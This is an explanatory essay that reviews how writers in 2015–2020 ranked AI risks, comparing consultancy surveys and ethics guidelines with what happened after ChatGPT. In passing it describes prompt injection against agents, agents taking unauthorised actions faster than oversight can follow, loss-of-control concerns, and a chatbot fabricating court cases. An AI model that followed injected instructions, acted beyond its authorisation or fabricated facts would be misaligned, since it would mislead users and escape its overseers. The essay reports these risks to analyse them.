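# What business, engineering and ethics writers of 2015–2020 expected AI risk to look like, and what happened

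## What AI meant in 2015–2020, and how the warnings can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does things people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face, spotting a fraudulent payment or holding a conversation. Between about 2015 and 2020, companies and governments began to buy such software in large quantities, and many writers published advice about it. They warned of biased decisions, chatbots that insult customers, accidents with self-driving cars and break-ins through connected devices. At the end of November 2022, the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public, and before long most people used "AI" to mean something different from what these writers had meant.

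Enough time has passed to check the AI warnings of 2015–2020. They appear in practitioner writing, meaning texts written to guide practice by people who built, sold, managed, advised on or set professional rules for AI. These people had to say which risks mattered before anyone knew the outcome, just as people who rank AI risks today must.

### What companies called AI

Most of what these writers called AI was prediction. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a long paper that grew out of a workshop at Swansea University in June 2019, offers a useful cross-section of views. Two of its contributors, Sujeet Sharma and J. B. Singh, defined AI in simple terms as "an advanced prediction technology". The usual method was machine learning, which means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. For example, a city might want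 to send its health inspectors to the restaurants most likely to fail. It fits a model to the records of past inspections, linking the features of each restaurant to its result, and then uses the model to score restaurants that nobody has inspected lately. Officials choose a cut-off score for inspection, which determines how many clean kitchens they will disturb and how many dirty ones they will miss.

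The same method could label things (tumour or no tumour on a breast scan) or rank them (which film to suggest next). It also had a well-known weakness called algorithmic bias, which means that a system consistently treats groups of people differently, usually to one group's disadvantage. Peter Asaro, a media scholar at The New School, gave a simple example in an essay excerpted in Public Seminar. If software bases a new employee's salary offer on past salaries, and women earned less than men in the past, it will continue to offer women less.

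Many chatbots, however, learned nothing. In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that most internet chatbots used canned scripts triggered by keywords. ELIZA, a 1960s program, used the same technique: it picked words out of a user's sentence and returned them in a question. Voice assistants were more elaborate but could be nearly as rigid. Jak Spencer, a designer who contributed to the Swansea paper, described a man with early dementia whose daughter had bought him a smart speaker. He wanted to "schedule an appointment in his diary", but the device responded only to "booking an event in the calendar", and he stopped using it.

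Driving software combined many predictions, such as whether an object was a pedestrian or a car would turn, with control of the wheel and brakes. By 2019 the early optimism about it had faded, and Spyros Samothrakis, another contributor, remarked that the technology, once thought imminent, now seemed to need years more work. All of these systems relied on the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday and industrial devices with sensors and a network connection. Marijn Janssen's contribution gives examples ranging from toothbrushes to refineries, and a Walmart test store sent 1.6 terabytes of data per second to the retailer's data centres. Because the devices supplied the models' data, writers often listed insecure devices and faulty models together as AI risks.

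### What large language models and agents changed

A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then do many different tasks on request. Haigh describes the change as one from recognition to generation, because earlier neural networks mostly sorted inputs into categories and the newer ones produce text and images. An auditor in 2019 could test a fraud model on the one task it was built for, but nobody has a complete list of what people will ask a language model to do. A page of fluent prose can also be wrong in many more ways than a score, which can only be too high or too low. One of these is fabrication (often called hallucination), in which a language model presents a false statement as fact.

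Access changed at the same time. ChatGPT is usually said to have gained more than 100 million users in two months, a figure that appears in Campaign Strategy's *AIs War On Truth* (2025). Within a few months of launching it, OpenAI let any developer build it into a product, according to Tech Policy Press. In the older picture, an organisation bought a system, tested it and trained its staff. Now an employee or a student could start using one right away, and the employer or university might find out later.

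The last change is the ability to act. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. Somebody still had to act on a scoring model's mistaken score, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone can step in. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, which was not a risk for a model that could only score restaurants. In prompt injection, outsiders hide instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This can happen because the model takes in both instructions and ordinary documents as text.

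### Who wrote the warnings, and for whom

Consultancies, which sold advice themselves, wrote for executives who were deciding what to buy. McKinsey's 2019 article on AI risks is a typical example. Engineering bodies wrote for their members. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Association for Computing Machinery issued ethical principles in 2017 and 2018, but Asaro notes that these were not binding. Company ethics teams wrote for customers, staff and the public. Google published its AI principles during an employee protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone video, and within a few years more than a hundred organisations had published principles.

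Asaro thinks the companies mainly wanted to head off binding law, and calls this "ethics washing". He is a campaigner as well as a scholar (he co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots), and probably not every ethics team was so cynical. Still, his point affects how to read the lists, because a company that wants to reassure its customers has more reason to name risks it can promise to manage than risks that would count against selling the product at all.

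Management scholars tended instead to write research agendas. Such a paper succeeds if it lists many open questions, and the scholars seldom had to say which question was most urgent.

The Swansea paper belongs mainly to this last group. Most of its 35 named authors were academics, but the others included a consultant from Capgemini and the head of e-governance for the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The editors invited experts to write three or four pages each and printed the seventeen pieces largely unedited. The paper is uneven as a result, but it is a good sample of opinion because the editors didn't merge the contributions into a single view.

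### A paper from 2019, reread in 2026

Many of the contributors' fears were predictable from the AI systems of the time. Rony Medaglia warned governments about biased algorithms, decisions that officials cannot explain, and personalised feeds that split the public into like-minded groups. Janssen asked who is responsible for a wrong decision when one firm supplies the sensor data and another the algorithm. Spencer cited Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist and sexist messages within a day. He also asked whether a driverless car should hit an 80-year-old or a 3-year-old.

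Santosh Misra, the e-governance chief, proposed the most developed remedy. Governments would examine every AI system under six headings, from ethics to misuse, before releasing it for public use, and each system would carry a scorecard based on standard test data. Misra also wrote the paper's only passage on large language models. In it he quoted OpenAI, which said it had released only a small version of GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, because it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive or abusive language at scale. The editors did not expect systems with general, human-like ability in the near future.

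Tom Crick, one of the co-authors, revisited the paper in June 2026 in *Seven years of AI research*. He credits it with treating AI as a "socio-technical" problem, one in which technology, institutions and people change together, and he thinks this framing has held. He writes that he and his colleagues did not fully anticipate how quickly AI would move from specialist systems into everyday work, or how much open public access would shorten the time between a new capability and the need to respond to it. Many institutions had to adapt in months when they might have expected to have years.

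The admission about speed is more useful than the credit for the socio-technical framing, because it is specific and bears on the practical advice. It is hard to think of a course of events after 2019 that would have shown AI not to be a socio-technical problem, so that framing was unlikely to be proved wrong. Misra's scorecard assumes that a government stands between the system and the public, but Crick describes ChatGPT as a new component that entered millions of workflows almost at once, with none of the testing that would normally come first.

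Agents make a second piece of the 2019 advice harder to follow. Dwivedi and colleagues concluded from the literature that AI needs "humans in the loop", people who check or approve what a system does. Crick now asks how to design oversight for systems that work faster than any such person realistically could.

### Four verdicts

Comparing a warning with later events can end in one of four verdicts.

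The simplest verdict is *named and occurred*. In the Swansea paper, Crispin Coombs warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A few years later, the American lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Haigh recounts that when the other side objected, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too. The most common evidence for this verdict is an incident like this one, a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

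The category *Named but smaller or later than expected* also includes harms that have not happened so far. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, believed in 2019 that enthusiasm for AI was turning into disillusionment, and that avoiding a third "AI winter", a collapse of funding after broken promises, mattered most. This was a risk to AI rather than from it, but it can be checked in the same way. No such winter came. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million, and Haigh wrote that developers expected to spend over $1 billion on each next-generation model.

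For *named but arrived by another route*, take OpenAI's fear about GPT-2. The company had in mind people who set out to deceive. In December 2022 the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa described what happened when his son asked a program built on OpenAI's technology for interesting details about the family. The answer gave Wadhwa a wife who worked at Microsoft and three children with jobs and degrees. Wadhwa (2022) had lost his actual wife to cancer three years before. Convincing false text had arrived, as predicted, but here nobody had tried to deceive anyone. (Deliberate deception is a separate warning and needs its own verdict.)

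*Barely named* is for harms that the writers left out or mentioned only in a phrase. The clearest case in the Swansea paper is the one Crick picks out, in which the public began using a general-purpose system before any institution had examined it.

The borders between the verdicts are not sharp, so choosing one takes judgment. Coombs's examples of people who relied too much on automation were pilots and air traffic controllers, and a strict reader might say that a lawyer's reliance on a chatbot is a different route to harm.

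### Traps in the scoring

The most common difficulty in checking these warnings is vague wording. A warning can be checked only if it says roughly who would suffer what harm, and how. Google's 2018 principles included a promise not to develop weapons, yet, by Asaro's account, the company's chief executive would not say whether Project Maven counted as a component of one. If the people who wrote a statement cannot apply it to a current case, later readers can hardly judge whether events bore it out. The Swansea paper is also vague in places. One of its tables lists "AI safety" as a challenge without further detail, so almost any accident would confirm it.

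Choosing texts with hindsight is harder to notice. Misra's paragraph on GPT-2 stands out today because readers know what came after GPT-2, but in 2019 it was one paragraph in a paper of about forty pages. The best-known early critique of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021, as VentureBeat noted two years later, so including it would make the foresight of 2015–2020 look much better than it was. Even participants' memories need checking against the documents. Crick recalls more than fifty contributors to the 2019 paper, but the title page lists 35 names. He may be counting people who only attended the workshop.

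A writer can also mention a possibility without forecasting it. In the Swansea paper, the economist Annie Tubadji wrote that AI "might explosively spread" before people had understood its consequences, but in the same paragraph she had people resisting AI products for a considerable time. Her subject was consumer taste, and her comparison was the Dutch tulip craze. A reader who counts only the first possibility, because it resembles early 2023, credits her with a correct prediction when she had raised two opposite possibilities. Kenneth and Leslie Le Meunier-FitzHugh, writing on sales, asked whether there would be "AI buyers purchasing from AI sales assistants". Agents make something close to this possible, but the question was posed as a topic for research, with no date, likelihood or particular harm attached. Among seventeen pieces by different writers, something was bound to match later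 events. A better test is what each writer put first and what he or she wanted readers to do about it.

The last trap is the self-defeating warning, which looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. OpenAI's decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2 shows how hard it is to identify one. If few cases of abuse were reported, the reason could be that the decision worked, that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use for deception, or that nobody was looking. To show that a warning worked, as some claim the early warnings about bias did, we need evidence that somebody changed a system because of it and that the changed system did less harm than the old one.

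## Which risks companies ranked highest, then and now

Consultancies described what businesses feared from AI in advice articles, where they could raise any risk, and in surveys, where managers chose from a fixed list. McKinsey has surveyed companies about AI risks since 2019, so its results are a useful long series. It changed the list of answers during that time, which partly explains why managers seem to have gone from worrying most about cybersecurity to worrying at least as much about AI systems that give wrong answers.

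### McKinsey's advice in 2019

McKinsey's *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, published in April 2019, traced AI failures to data, technology, security, models and human interaction. McKinsey disagreed with executives who felt safe because their firms had nothing like self-driving cars, or because they thought years of data analysis had already given them the right controls.

McKinsey described the data risk as companies losing track of what their data contained. For example, a hospital might remove a patient's name from one section of a medical record but leave it in the doctor's notes, where an AI system would still read it. McKinsey used "technology" to mean the systems around the model. One large financial institution's compliance software missed trading problems because the data feeds no longer included all customer trades. In the security example, fraudsters could combine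 harmless-looking marketing, health and financial data to create false identities.

Models could be biased, for instance if the training data included too few people from some group. They could also become unstable, or reject loan applicants who then didn't know what they could do about it. McKinsey classed as human interaction risks the drivers and machine operators who fail to notice that a system needs overruling, or who overrule it wrongly. A sales team that sells better to some kinds of customer might also unintentionally train a sales tool to exclude the others.

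One of McKinsey's warnings about models was that software vendors were adding AI features to products that companies already used, often with little announcement, so an executive who had never bought an AI system might have one anyway. AI did later enter many companies without a decision to buy it. After 2022, however, employees could bring it in more directly by opening a chatbot in a browser, which McKinsey had not mentioned. The warning is best classed as *named but arrived by another route*.

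McKinsey limited the article to direct consequences of building and using AI. It excluded job losses from automation and the gradual loss of skills, such as doctors' ability to diagnose, though it expected both to get more attention in time. A company that used the article as its checklist would not have prepared for either risk.

Two banks served as models of good practice. At the first, in Europe, the chief operating officer brought together leaders from business, IT, security and risk management to decide which risks were greatest. They ranked poor or biased product recommendations unexpectedly close to the top. The bank then decided when a loan officer or relationship manager had to see a recommendation before the customer did, for example because the customer might have just lost a family member. It also required managers to have a fallback plan in case a model's performance drifted.

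The other bank, a global one, wanted to use machine learning in customer credit decisions and to see exactly how the model reached them. It banned types of model too complex to inspect. The simpler models predicted somewhat less accurately, which cost the bank money, but staff had more confidence in them and could check them more easily for bias.

Both remedies suit a system built for one task, and a bank would struggle to apply the first to a general-purpose chatbot. A ban on models too complex to inspect would presumably rule out every large language model. McKinsey describes what the two unnamed banks did but gives no figures on whether their customers came to less harm. The examples give a decent idea of what careful companies considered good practice in 2019, but they are weak evidence that it worked.

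### Ten risks to choose from

In June 2020, 2,395 people answered McKinsey's online survey on AI. Of these, 1,151 said that their organisations had adopted AI in at least one business function, and only they received the questions about risk. McKinsey offered them ten risks and asked which ones their organisation considered relevant and which ones it was working to mitigate. McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020) sets the results beside those of 2019:

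| Risk | Relevant, 2019 (%) | Relevant, 2020 (%) | Mitigating, 2019 (%) | Mitigating, 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 62 | 62 | 48 | 51 |
| Regulatory compliance | 50 | 48 | 35 | 38 |
| Personal privacy | 45 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| Explainability (being able to say how a model reached a decision) | 39 | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| Organisational reputation | 34 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Job displacement | 35 | 31 | 17 | 19 |
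| Equity and fairness | 26 | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| Physical safety | 16 | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| National security | 9 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Political stability | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

Cybersecurity was the only risk that a majority considered relevant in 2020. Equity and fairness, which covers algorithmic bias, went from 26 to 24 percent. Roger Burkhardt, a McKinsey partner, was surprised by the lack of progress after so much publicity about racial bias and age-targeted job advertisements. Physical safety rose three points but stayed below 20 percent. McKinsey found a statistically significant increase in relevance only for national security.

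These percentages are the share of respondents who thought a risk applied to their own organisation. McKinsey did not report how likely or serious respondents thought each risk was, so the percentages do not show which risks they considered most dangerous. Burkhardt pointed out that physical safety matters only in some industries. An insurer has little reason to select it, while a carmaker may consider it more serious than the other nine risks combined. Burkhardt also remarked that cybersecurity is relevant to any organisation with a device connected to the internet. That would be true even if the organisation had no AI, so some of the 62 percent who selected cybersecurity were probably worried about computers in general.

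The managers' answers also differ from McKinsey's emphasis. In the 2019 article, McKinsey named privacy violations, discrimination, accidents and the manipulation of political systems as the most visible harms. A year later, managers ranked compliance with regulations second, equity seventh, physical safety eighth and political stability last. This makes sense if they were thinking mainly about what could get their company into trouble. Privacy, the only one of McKinsey's four harms that managers ranked high, was also the subject of new laws in Europe and California.

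More companies recognised each risk than were acting on it. The gap was widest for explainability, which 41 percent considered relevant and 25 percent were working on. For equity and fairness, the figures were 24 and 14 percent. Companies that credited AI with a fifth or more of their operating profit were 2.6 times more likely than others to be managing equity and fairness risks.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) gives some of the reasons companies left AI risks unaddressed. Respondents most often said that their companies lacked the capacity to deal with every risk and had to set priorities. Among companies with lower returns from AI, 29 percent were unsure how exposed they were, compared with 17 percent of the companies most successful with AI. Respondents in emerging economies were more likely than others to say that their companies had formally assessed mitigation and found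 it would cost more than the incidents it prevented.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) reported no substantial increase since 2019 in the mitigation of any AI risk. If a predicted harm had not appeared by 2022, the warnings about it probably did not prevent it by prompting a wave of new precautions inside companies. The minority of companies already taking precautions may have got better at them, which a count of companies would not show.

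In its survey for 2019, PwC (2018) asked 1,001 respondents which steps their organisations would take that year to make AI systems "trustworthy, fair, and stable". The steps were to strengthen security, make models transparent and explainable, make systems ethical and legal, improve governance, and test for bias. These overlap with McKinsey's ten risks, but consultants wrote both lists, so the overlap may only show that consultants thought alike. Respondents who worried mainly about a system giving wrong answers had no way to say so, although PwC's security option included validation and monitoring, which could catch such errors.

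### What companies reported later

In 2023 and 2024 McKinsey asked only about the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In 2025 it went back to asking about AI in general, and also asked what had already gone wrong. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that 51 percent of respondents at organisations using AI had seen at least one negative consequence in the past year, and 30 percent had seen one that came from inaccuracy. Inaccuracy is a broad term that covers both a sales forecast that is too high and fabrication, which has its own causes in the way language models learn.

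The average number of risks a company was managing had doubled, from two in 2022 to four. Companies were also more likely to be working on a risk if it had already hurt them. The risks that companies mitigate therefore partly reflect their recent mishaps, and are not a good guide to what will go wrong next. They don't fully reflect those mishaps either, since explainability was the second most common source of trouble but not among the risks companies most often worked on.

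The companies that profited most from AI reported more bad consequences than the others, particularly with intellectual property and regulatory compliance. Alexander Sukharevsky, a co-author, suggests this is because they use AI for more critical work. They also had twice as many uses for it, so more could go wrong, and they may look harder for faults. A company that reports no problems may be careful, may use AI very little, or may not have checked.

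For its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey ran a separate survey of about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the respondents, 74 percent called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72 percent said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the main obstacle to using agents on a large scale. In almost every category, more companies still recognised the risk than acted on it, and the gap was especially wide for intellectual property and privacy.

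The latest survey ran in May and June 2026, with 1,719 participants. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) lists "unauthorized or unintended action" among the risks that companies are working to mitigate. It also splits cybersecurity into AI-driven social engineering, in which attackers use AI to trick people into giving them access or information, and the use of AI to exploit technical flaws. The companies that profited most from AI were much more likely than others to be working to mitigate unauthorised action and the exploitation of technical flaws.

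Those companies were also more than three times as likely to be using agents at scale in most parts of the business, which may explain their concern. Among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, the share using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Job displacement is still among the risks companies list, although job cuts have so far fallen well short of what managers expected.

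### Answers that nobody could give

The 2020 list did not include inaccuracy, intellectual property or unauthorised action, so managers who feared these risks could not report them. The surveys therefore cannot show that managers changed their minds about inaccuracy between 2020 and 2026.

McKinsey added each new risk to its survey after the technology behind it was already in use. In 2021 the survey still listed the same ten risks. McKinsey added inaccuracy and intellectual property infringement in 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release. Unauthorised or unintended action was absent in early 2024 but on the list by the summer of 2025, when companies were starting to use agents. By then the list had fourteen risks, and it grew to fifteen in 2026 when McKinsey split the cybersecurity item.

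Companies were already having trouble with inaccurate AI before 2023. McKinsey's 2020 survey recorded the problem, but as an effect of COVID-19 rather than a risk of AI. In questions about the pandemic, it asked whether AI models had "misperformed" since the crisis began. Among respondents at the companies earning most from AI, 32 percent said this had happened in marketing and sales, 21 percent in product development and 19 percent in service operations. The pandemic had quickly moved customers online, and models fitted to their earlier habits would naturally go wrong.

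Some managers who worried about wrong answers in 2020 probably chose a different risk in the survey. In the same publication, the head of AI transformation at a materials manufacturer said the company used the simplest models it could because workers had to trust a tool before they would follow its recommendations for running dangerous equipment. McKinsey presented this as an example of explainability, but the danger to the workers was bad advice. If other companies reasoned similarly, some of the 74 percent who now name inaccuracy would have chosen explainability, reputation or safety in 2020.

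A list can also distort answers in the opposite direction, by prompting people to tick a risk they would never have raised themselves. A manager who has given no thought to agents may still tick "unauthorized or unintended action" because it sounds relevant.

The 2019 article offers a partial check, because McKinsey was free to choose which risks to mention. It mentions misdiagnosed patients, unstable models and poor recommendations to bank customers, which are all forms of wrong output. It does not mention infringement of intellectual property, and the closest it comes is a software developer's worry that its own code might leak. Nor does it mention systems that go beyond what their users have allowed, although it warns that disgruntled employees or outsiders might deliberately misuse an AI application to do damage.

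On this evidence, inaccuracy was *named but arrived by another route*. McKinsey had in mind a faulty score or recommendation, and companies later also had to deal with fluent false text. In McKinsey's writing for executives, intellectual property and unauthorised action were *barely named*. That verdict applies to the consultants who wrote the article and the questionnaire. We don't know what managers would have said in 2020, because nobody asked them an open-ended question.

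### Different respondents and different questions

Even for risks that were on every list, figures from different years can't safely be compared directly, because different groups of people answered. In 2020 fewer than half of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations that had adopted AI, so the risk questions went to a group of relatively early users. In 2025 McKinsey asked them of 1,753 of its 1,993 participants. It had also changed its definition of use. In 2019 a company had to have built at least one AI capability into a product or business process, but by 2025 regular use in one business function was enough.

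The winter survey had a narrower group of respondents, all of whom had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. They were more likely than a sales manager to see risks, because looking for them is often part of their job. They were also asked whether a risk was "highly relevant", which sounds like a stricter test than the 2020 one. The rise in cybersecurity from 62 to 72 percent may be due to greater danger, better-informed respondents or different wording, and there is no way to separate the three using these figures. Before the winter survey, the share in developed economies had fallen from 63 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2021.

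Two of McKinsey's results show how much survey wording can matter. In the summer of 2025, 51 percent of respondents reported at least one negative consequence from AI. About six months later, in the winter survey, about 8 percent of organisations reported an AI-related incident, a share that McKinsey described as stable. People probably call something an incident only when it is serious enough to report to someone, whereas a "negative consequence" could be a wrong number in a report that somebody had to correct. That is a more likely explanation for the gap than AI becoming six times safer in half a year. An organisation deciding how much to spend on AI safety would reach very different conclusions from the two figures.

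Figures like these also change meaning as other writers repeat them. CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, written for people who run customer service, warns that when AI can act, "errors can become actions", and cites the 51 and 30 percent figures as a sign that the danger is not just theoretical. The warning may well be right, but the figures don't show that, because they cover every use of AI, and only 23 percent of respondents said their organisations were using agents at scale anywhere.

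Comparisons within a single survey are safer, because the same people answered the same question at the same time. In the winter survey, inaccuracy and cybersecurity were about equally common concerns among people responsible for AI governance. In the 2025 survey, inaccuracy was the most common source of actual trouble. Cybersecurity has ranked at or near the top since 2019, although the word has come to cover more. The security example in the 2019 article was about criminals exploiting data that companies had collected for their AI systems. Both cybersecurity items in the 2026 list are about attackers who use AI themselves.

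### The interest of the seller

McKinsey and PwC sell advice on managing the risks they ask about. McKinsey's *Getting to know—and manage—your biggest AI risks*, for example, recommends that companies catalogue their AI risks using a six-by-six grid of risk categories and business contexts. A company that believes it faces many risks and manages them badly is more likely to pay for help with such a catalogue.

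This interest seems to affect how McKinsey presents some of its results. In the winter survey, organisations that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI were much more likely to report substantial profits from AI. McKinsey takes this as support for its view that such spending helps to create value and is "not a tax on innovation". But the profits could have come before the spending. An organisation that can spend this much is probably large and has probably invested heavily in AI already, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that larger organisations are further ahead with AI in general.

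McKinsey also writes that confidence in how organisations respond to incidents has declined, and notes that almost 60 percent of respondents who had experienced an incident held "satisfactory or negative views" of the response. McKinsey therefore treats people who found the response satisfactory as evidence of low confidence. Only about 40 respondents, or 8 percent of about 500 organisations, had experienced an incident, so the 60 percent is about two dozen.

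Companies that sell risk advice benefit from high numbers, but they have no obvious reason to rank inaccuracy above cybersecurity, or the reverse, since they can sell help with either. The order of the risks is therefore probably more trustworthy than the percentages. Job losses might be an exception, because consultancies also advise companies on automation, which could explain why the 2019 article excluded job losses. But McKinsey included job displacement in its survey that same year, and 35 percent of respondents called it relevant, more than chose equity and fairness.

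## What ethics guidelines covered and left out

Unlike McKinsey's respondents, who had to choose from a list of risks, people writing AI ethics guidelines could raise any subject. Companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of these guidelines in the late 2010s, and researchers soon began counting the topics they covered. Fairness, privacy and transparency appeared frequently. False statements by AI systems rarely appeared, and political manipulation and loss of control appeared in only a minority of guidelines.

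The researchers used content analysis. They searched for documents, decided which ones qualified, and attached a short label, or code, to every passage that made an ethical point. They then grouped similar codes into themes and counted how many documents contained each theme. For example, "explainability" and "disclosure" might both go under transparency.

The count shows which harms the writers thought worth mentioning, but not how likely or serious they thought those harms were. A company might mention privacy because it expects a leak, because the law requires it or because customers keep asking, and each mention would count the same. Omissions are even harder to interpret. The writers may not have thought of a risk, or they may have found it far-fetched, left it to somebody else or preferred not to raise it with customers.

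### Three counts of the same kind of text

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents on AI ethics, 88 percent of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from Britain, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. They identified eleven principles in these documents. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No other principle appeared in more than half. Sustainability appeared in 14, and solidarity, which mostly concerned support for people who lose their jobs, in six.

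Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines and applied a stricter rule. A theme counted only if the authors gave it at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline was too short for that. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a third count, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which they published in January 2020. They chose 36 prominent documents and sorted the contents into eight themes. Five themes are close enough to compare across the three studies:

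| Theme | Jobin's 84 documents (%) | Hagendorff's 22 (%) | Fjeld's 36 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81 | 82 | 100 |
| Transparency | 87 | 73 | 94 |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71 | 77 | 97 |
| Safety and security, or avoiding harm | 71 | 73 | 81 |
| Privacy | 56 | 82 | 97 |

All five themes were common in each study, but the share of guidelines covering privacy ranges from 56 to 97 percent, even though the studies were done at almost the same time. The choice of documents probably explains most of the gap. Jobin and colleagues included specialised texts, such as a German report on automated driving and a statement by radiologists, whose authors had less reason to cover every general principle. Differences in coding also affect the figures. Hagendorff, for example, counted explainability separately from transparency and found it in only 45 percent of the guidelines he reviewed.

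Each document also counts once, whatever its length. The shortest in Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's list of principles, has 75 words, and the longest, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), has more than 108,000. The 22 guidelines are not independent of one another, since four are reports from one research organisation, the AI Now Institute, and two are successive versions of the IEEE text.

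Authors who used the same word often wanted different things. Jobin and colleagues found that calls for transparency could mean publishing source code, explaining how a company uses data, admitting a system's limitations or naming the person responsible for it. Some remedies also conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets might reduce bias, but collecting them makes it harder to give people control over their own data. Writers therefore agreed much less on what to do than one might expect from the 73 documents that mention transparency.

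### What the authors meant by harm

In the guidelines, harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, according to Jobin and colleagues. These are the harms one would expect from scoring models, data collection and self-driving cars. Some documents also mentioned hacking and cyberwarfare, and a few mentioned psychological harm or the loss of skills. The harms that Jobin and colleagues describe do not include false statements by an AI system, even though their collection included Microsoft's ten guidelines for developers of conversational bots.

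Hagendorff looked for omissions and found that hardly any guideline discussed the political abuse of AI through automated propaganda, election fraud or deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). Only two covered the hidden burdens of AI, such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data and moderating content. None mentioned the industry's funding of university research. None examined in detail where algorithms make better or worse decisions than people, which is surprising because anyone deciding whether to buy a scoring system needs to know that.

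Most of the ethics guidelines in Hagendorff's sample barely mentioned political manipulation. The main exception was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report devoted to misuse, which is an unusual document to call an ethics guideline.

Hagendorff noticed that the most common themes in the guidelines were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could hope to develop them. Google, Microsoft and Facebook, for example, already offered tools to detect or reduce bias. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer to name risks they can promise to manage. But many countries already had laws on privacy and discrimination, so companies had a legal reason to put these subjects near the top of the list whether or not a technical fix existed.

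He also suggested that male authors had shaped the guidelines around rules and calculation and neglected care and social relationships. As evidence, he noted that reports from AI Now, an organisation led by women, paid more attention to the social and ecological context of AI. This is weak evidence for a claim about gender, because AI Now differs from a technology company in many other ways.

Hagendorff is least reliable on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of task. In a preprint of his paper, Hagendorff (2019) wrote that none of the guidelines discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI, and called this the most striking omission. In the published version, he still wrote that they did not discuss AGI, but thought the omission could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative".

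Some of the guidelines Hagendorff sampled contradict him. OpenAI's charter is mainly about AGI and warns that competition could leave too little time for safety precautions. The Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. Hagendorff's table has no row for AGI, so readers could not have spotted the mistake from his counts. Loss of control appeared in only a minority of guidelines.

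### The IEEE and the EU expert group

The IEEE published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019, after two public drafts. It covers 18 of Hagendorff's themes, more than any other guideline in his sample. One of its eight general principles, awareness of misuse, is that a system's creators should guard against the ways other people might abuse it.

Its chapter on affective computing, the design of systems that recognise or imitate emotion, is the most relevant to today's chatbots. The chapter covers people who form intimate relationships with machines, and machines that nudge or deceive their users. It did not predict that a general-purpose text generator would become a companion for many people, but a company that sells such a product could still use the chapter's questions.

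The drafts covered loss of control more fully than the finished 2019 edition. Both had a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which the 2019 edition left out.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. They are more practical than most because they also include a long list of questions that organisations can use to assess their own systems.

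For language systems, the group mainly wanted people to know when they are dealing with a machine, and one of its questions is specifically about chatbots. That was a sensible precaution against bots that pose as humans, but it does little to protect people from fabricated answers, because those who relied on ChatGPT's false answers generally knew they were using a machine.

The group wrote about misuse mainly as attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data. For loss of control, it asked whether a system had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. A stop button is more useful for a robot arm than for a software agent, which may already have sent an email by the time someone presses it. The group also advised readers to keep longer-term concerns in view, but noted that many people considered AGI and superintelligence unrealistic.

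### Later lists of risks

Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and several universities later produced a much closer description of what was coming. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, began work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
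- leaks of private or sensitive information
- false or misleading information
- malicious use, such as personalised scams and code for cyberattacks
- harms from conversation with a system that seems human, including too much trust in it
- environmental costs, unequal access, and damage to jobs and creative work

They also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so readers could tell which warnings already had supporting evidence. The guidelines seldom made this distinction, and readers cannot recover it by counting themes.

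The discussion of false information is the most impressive part in hindsight. Weidinger and colleagues warned of bad legal and medical advice from language models. They expected this because a model learns statistical patterns in text, which are a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

Weidinger and colleagues had an advantage over people writing in 2019 because they were studying one technology that already existed. Hagendorff had complained that guidelines referred almost entirely to "AI" in general and rarely to anything more specific. It is much easier to predict how an existing text generator will go wrong than how "AI" in general will.

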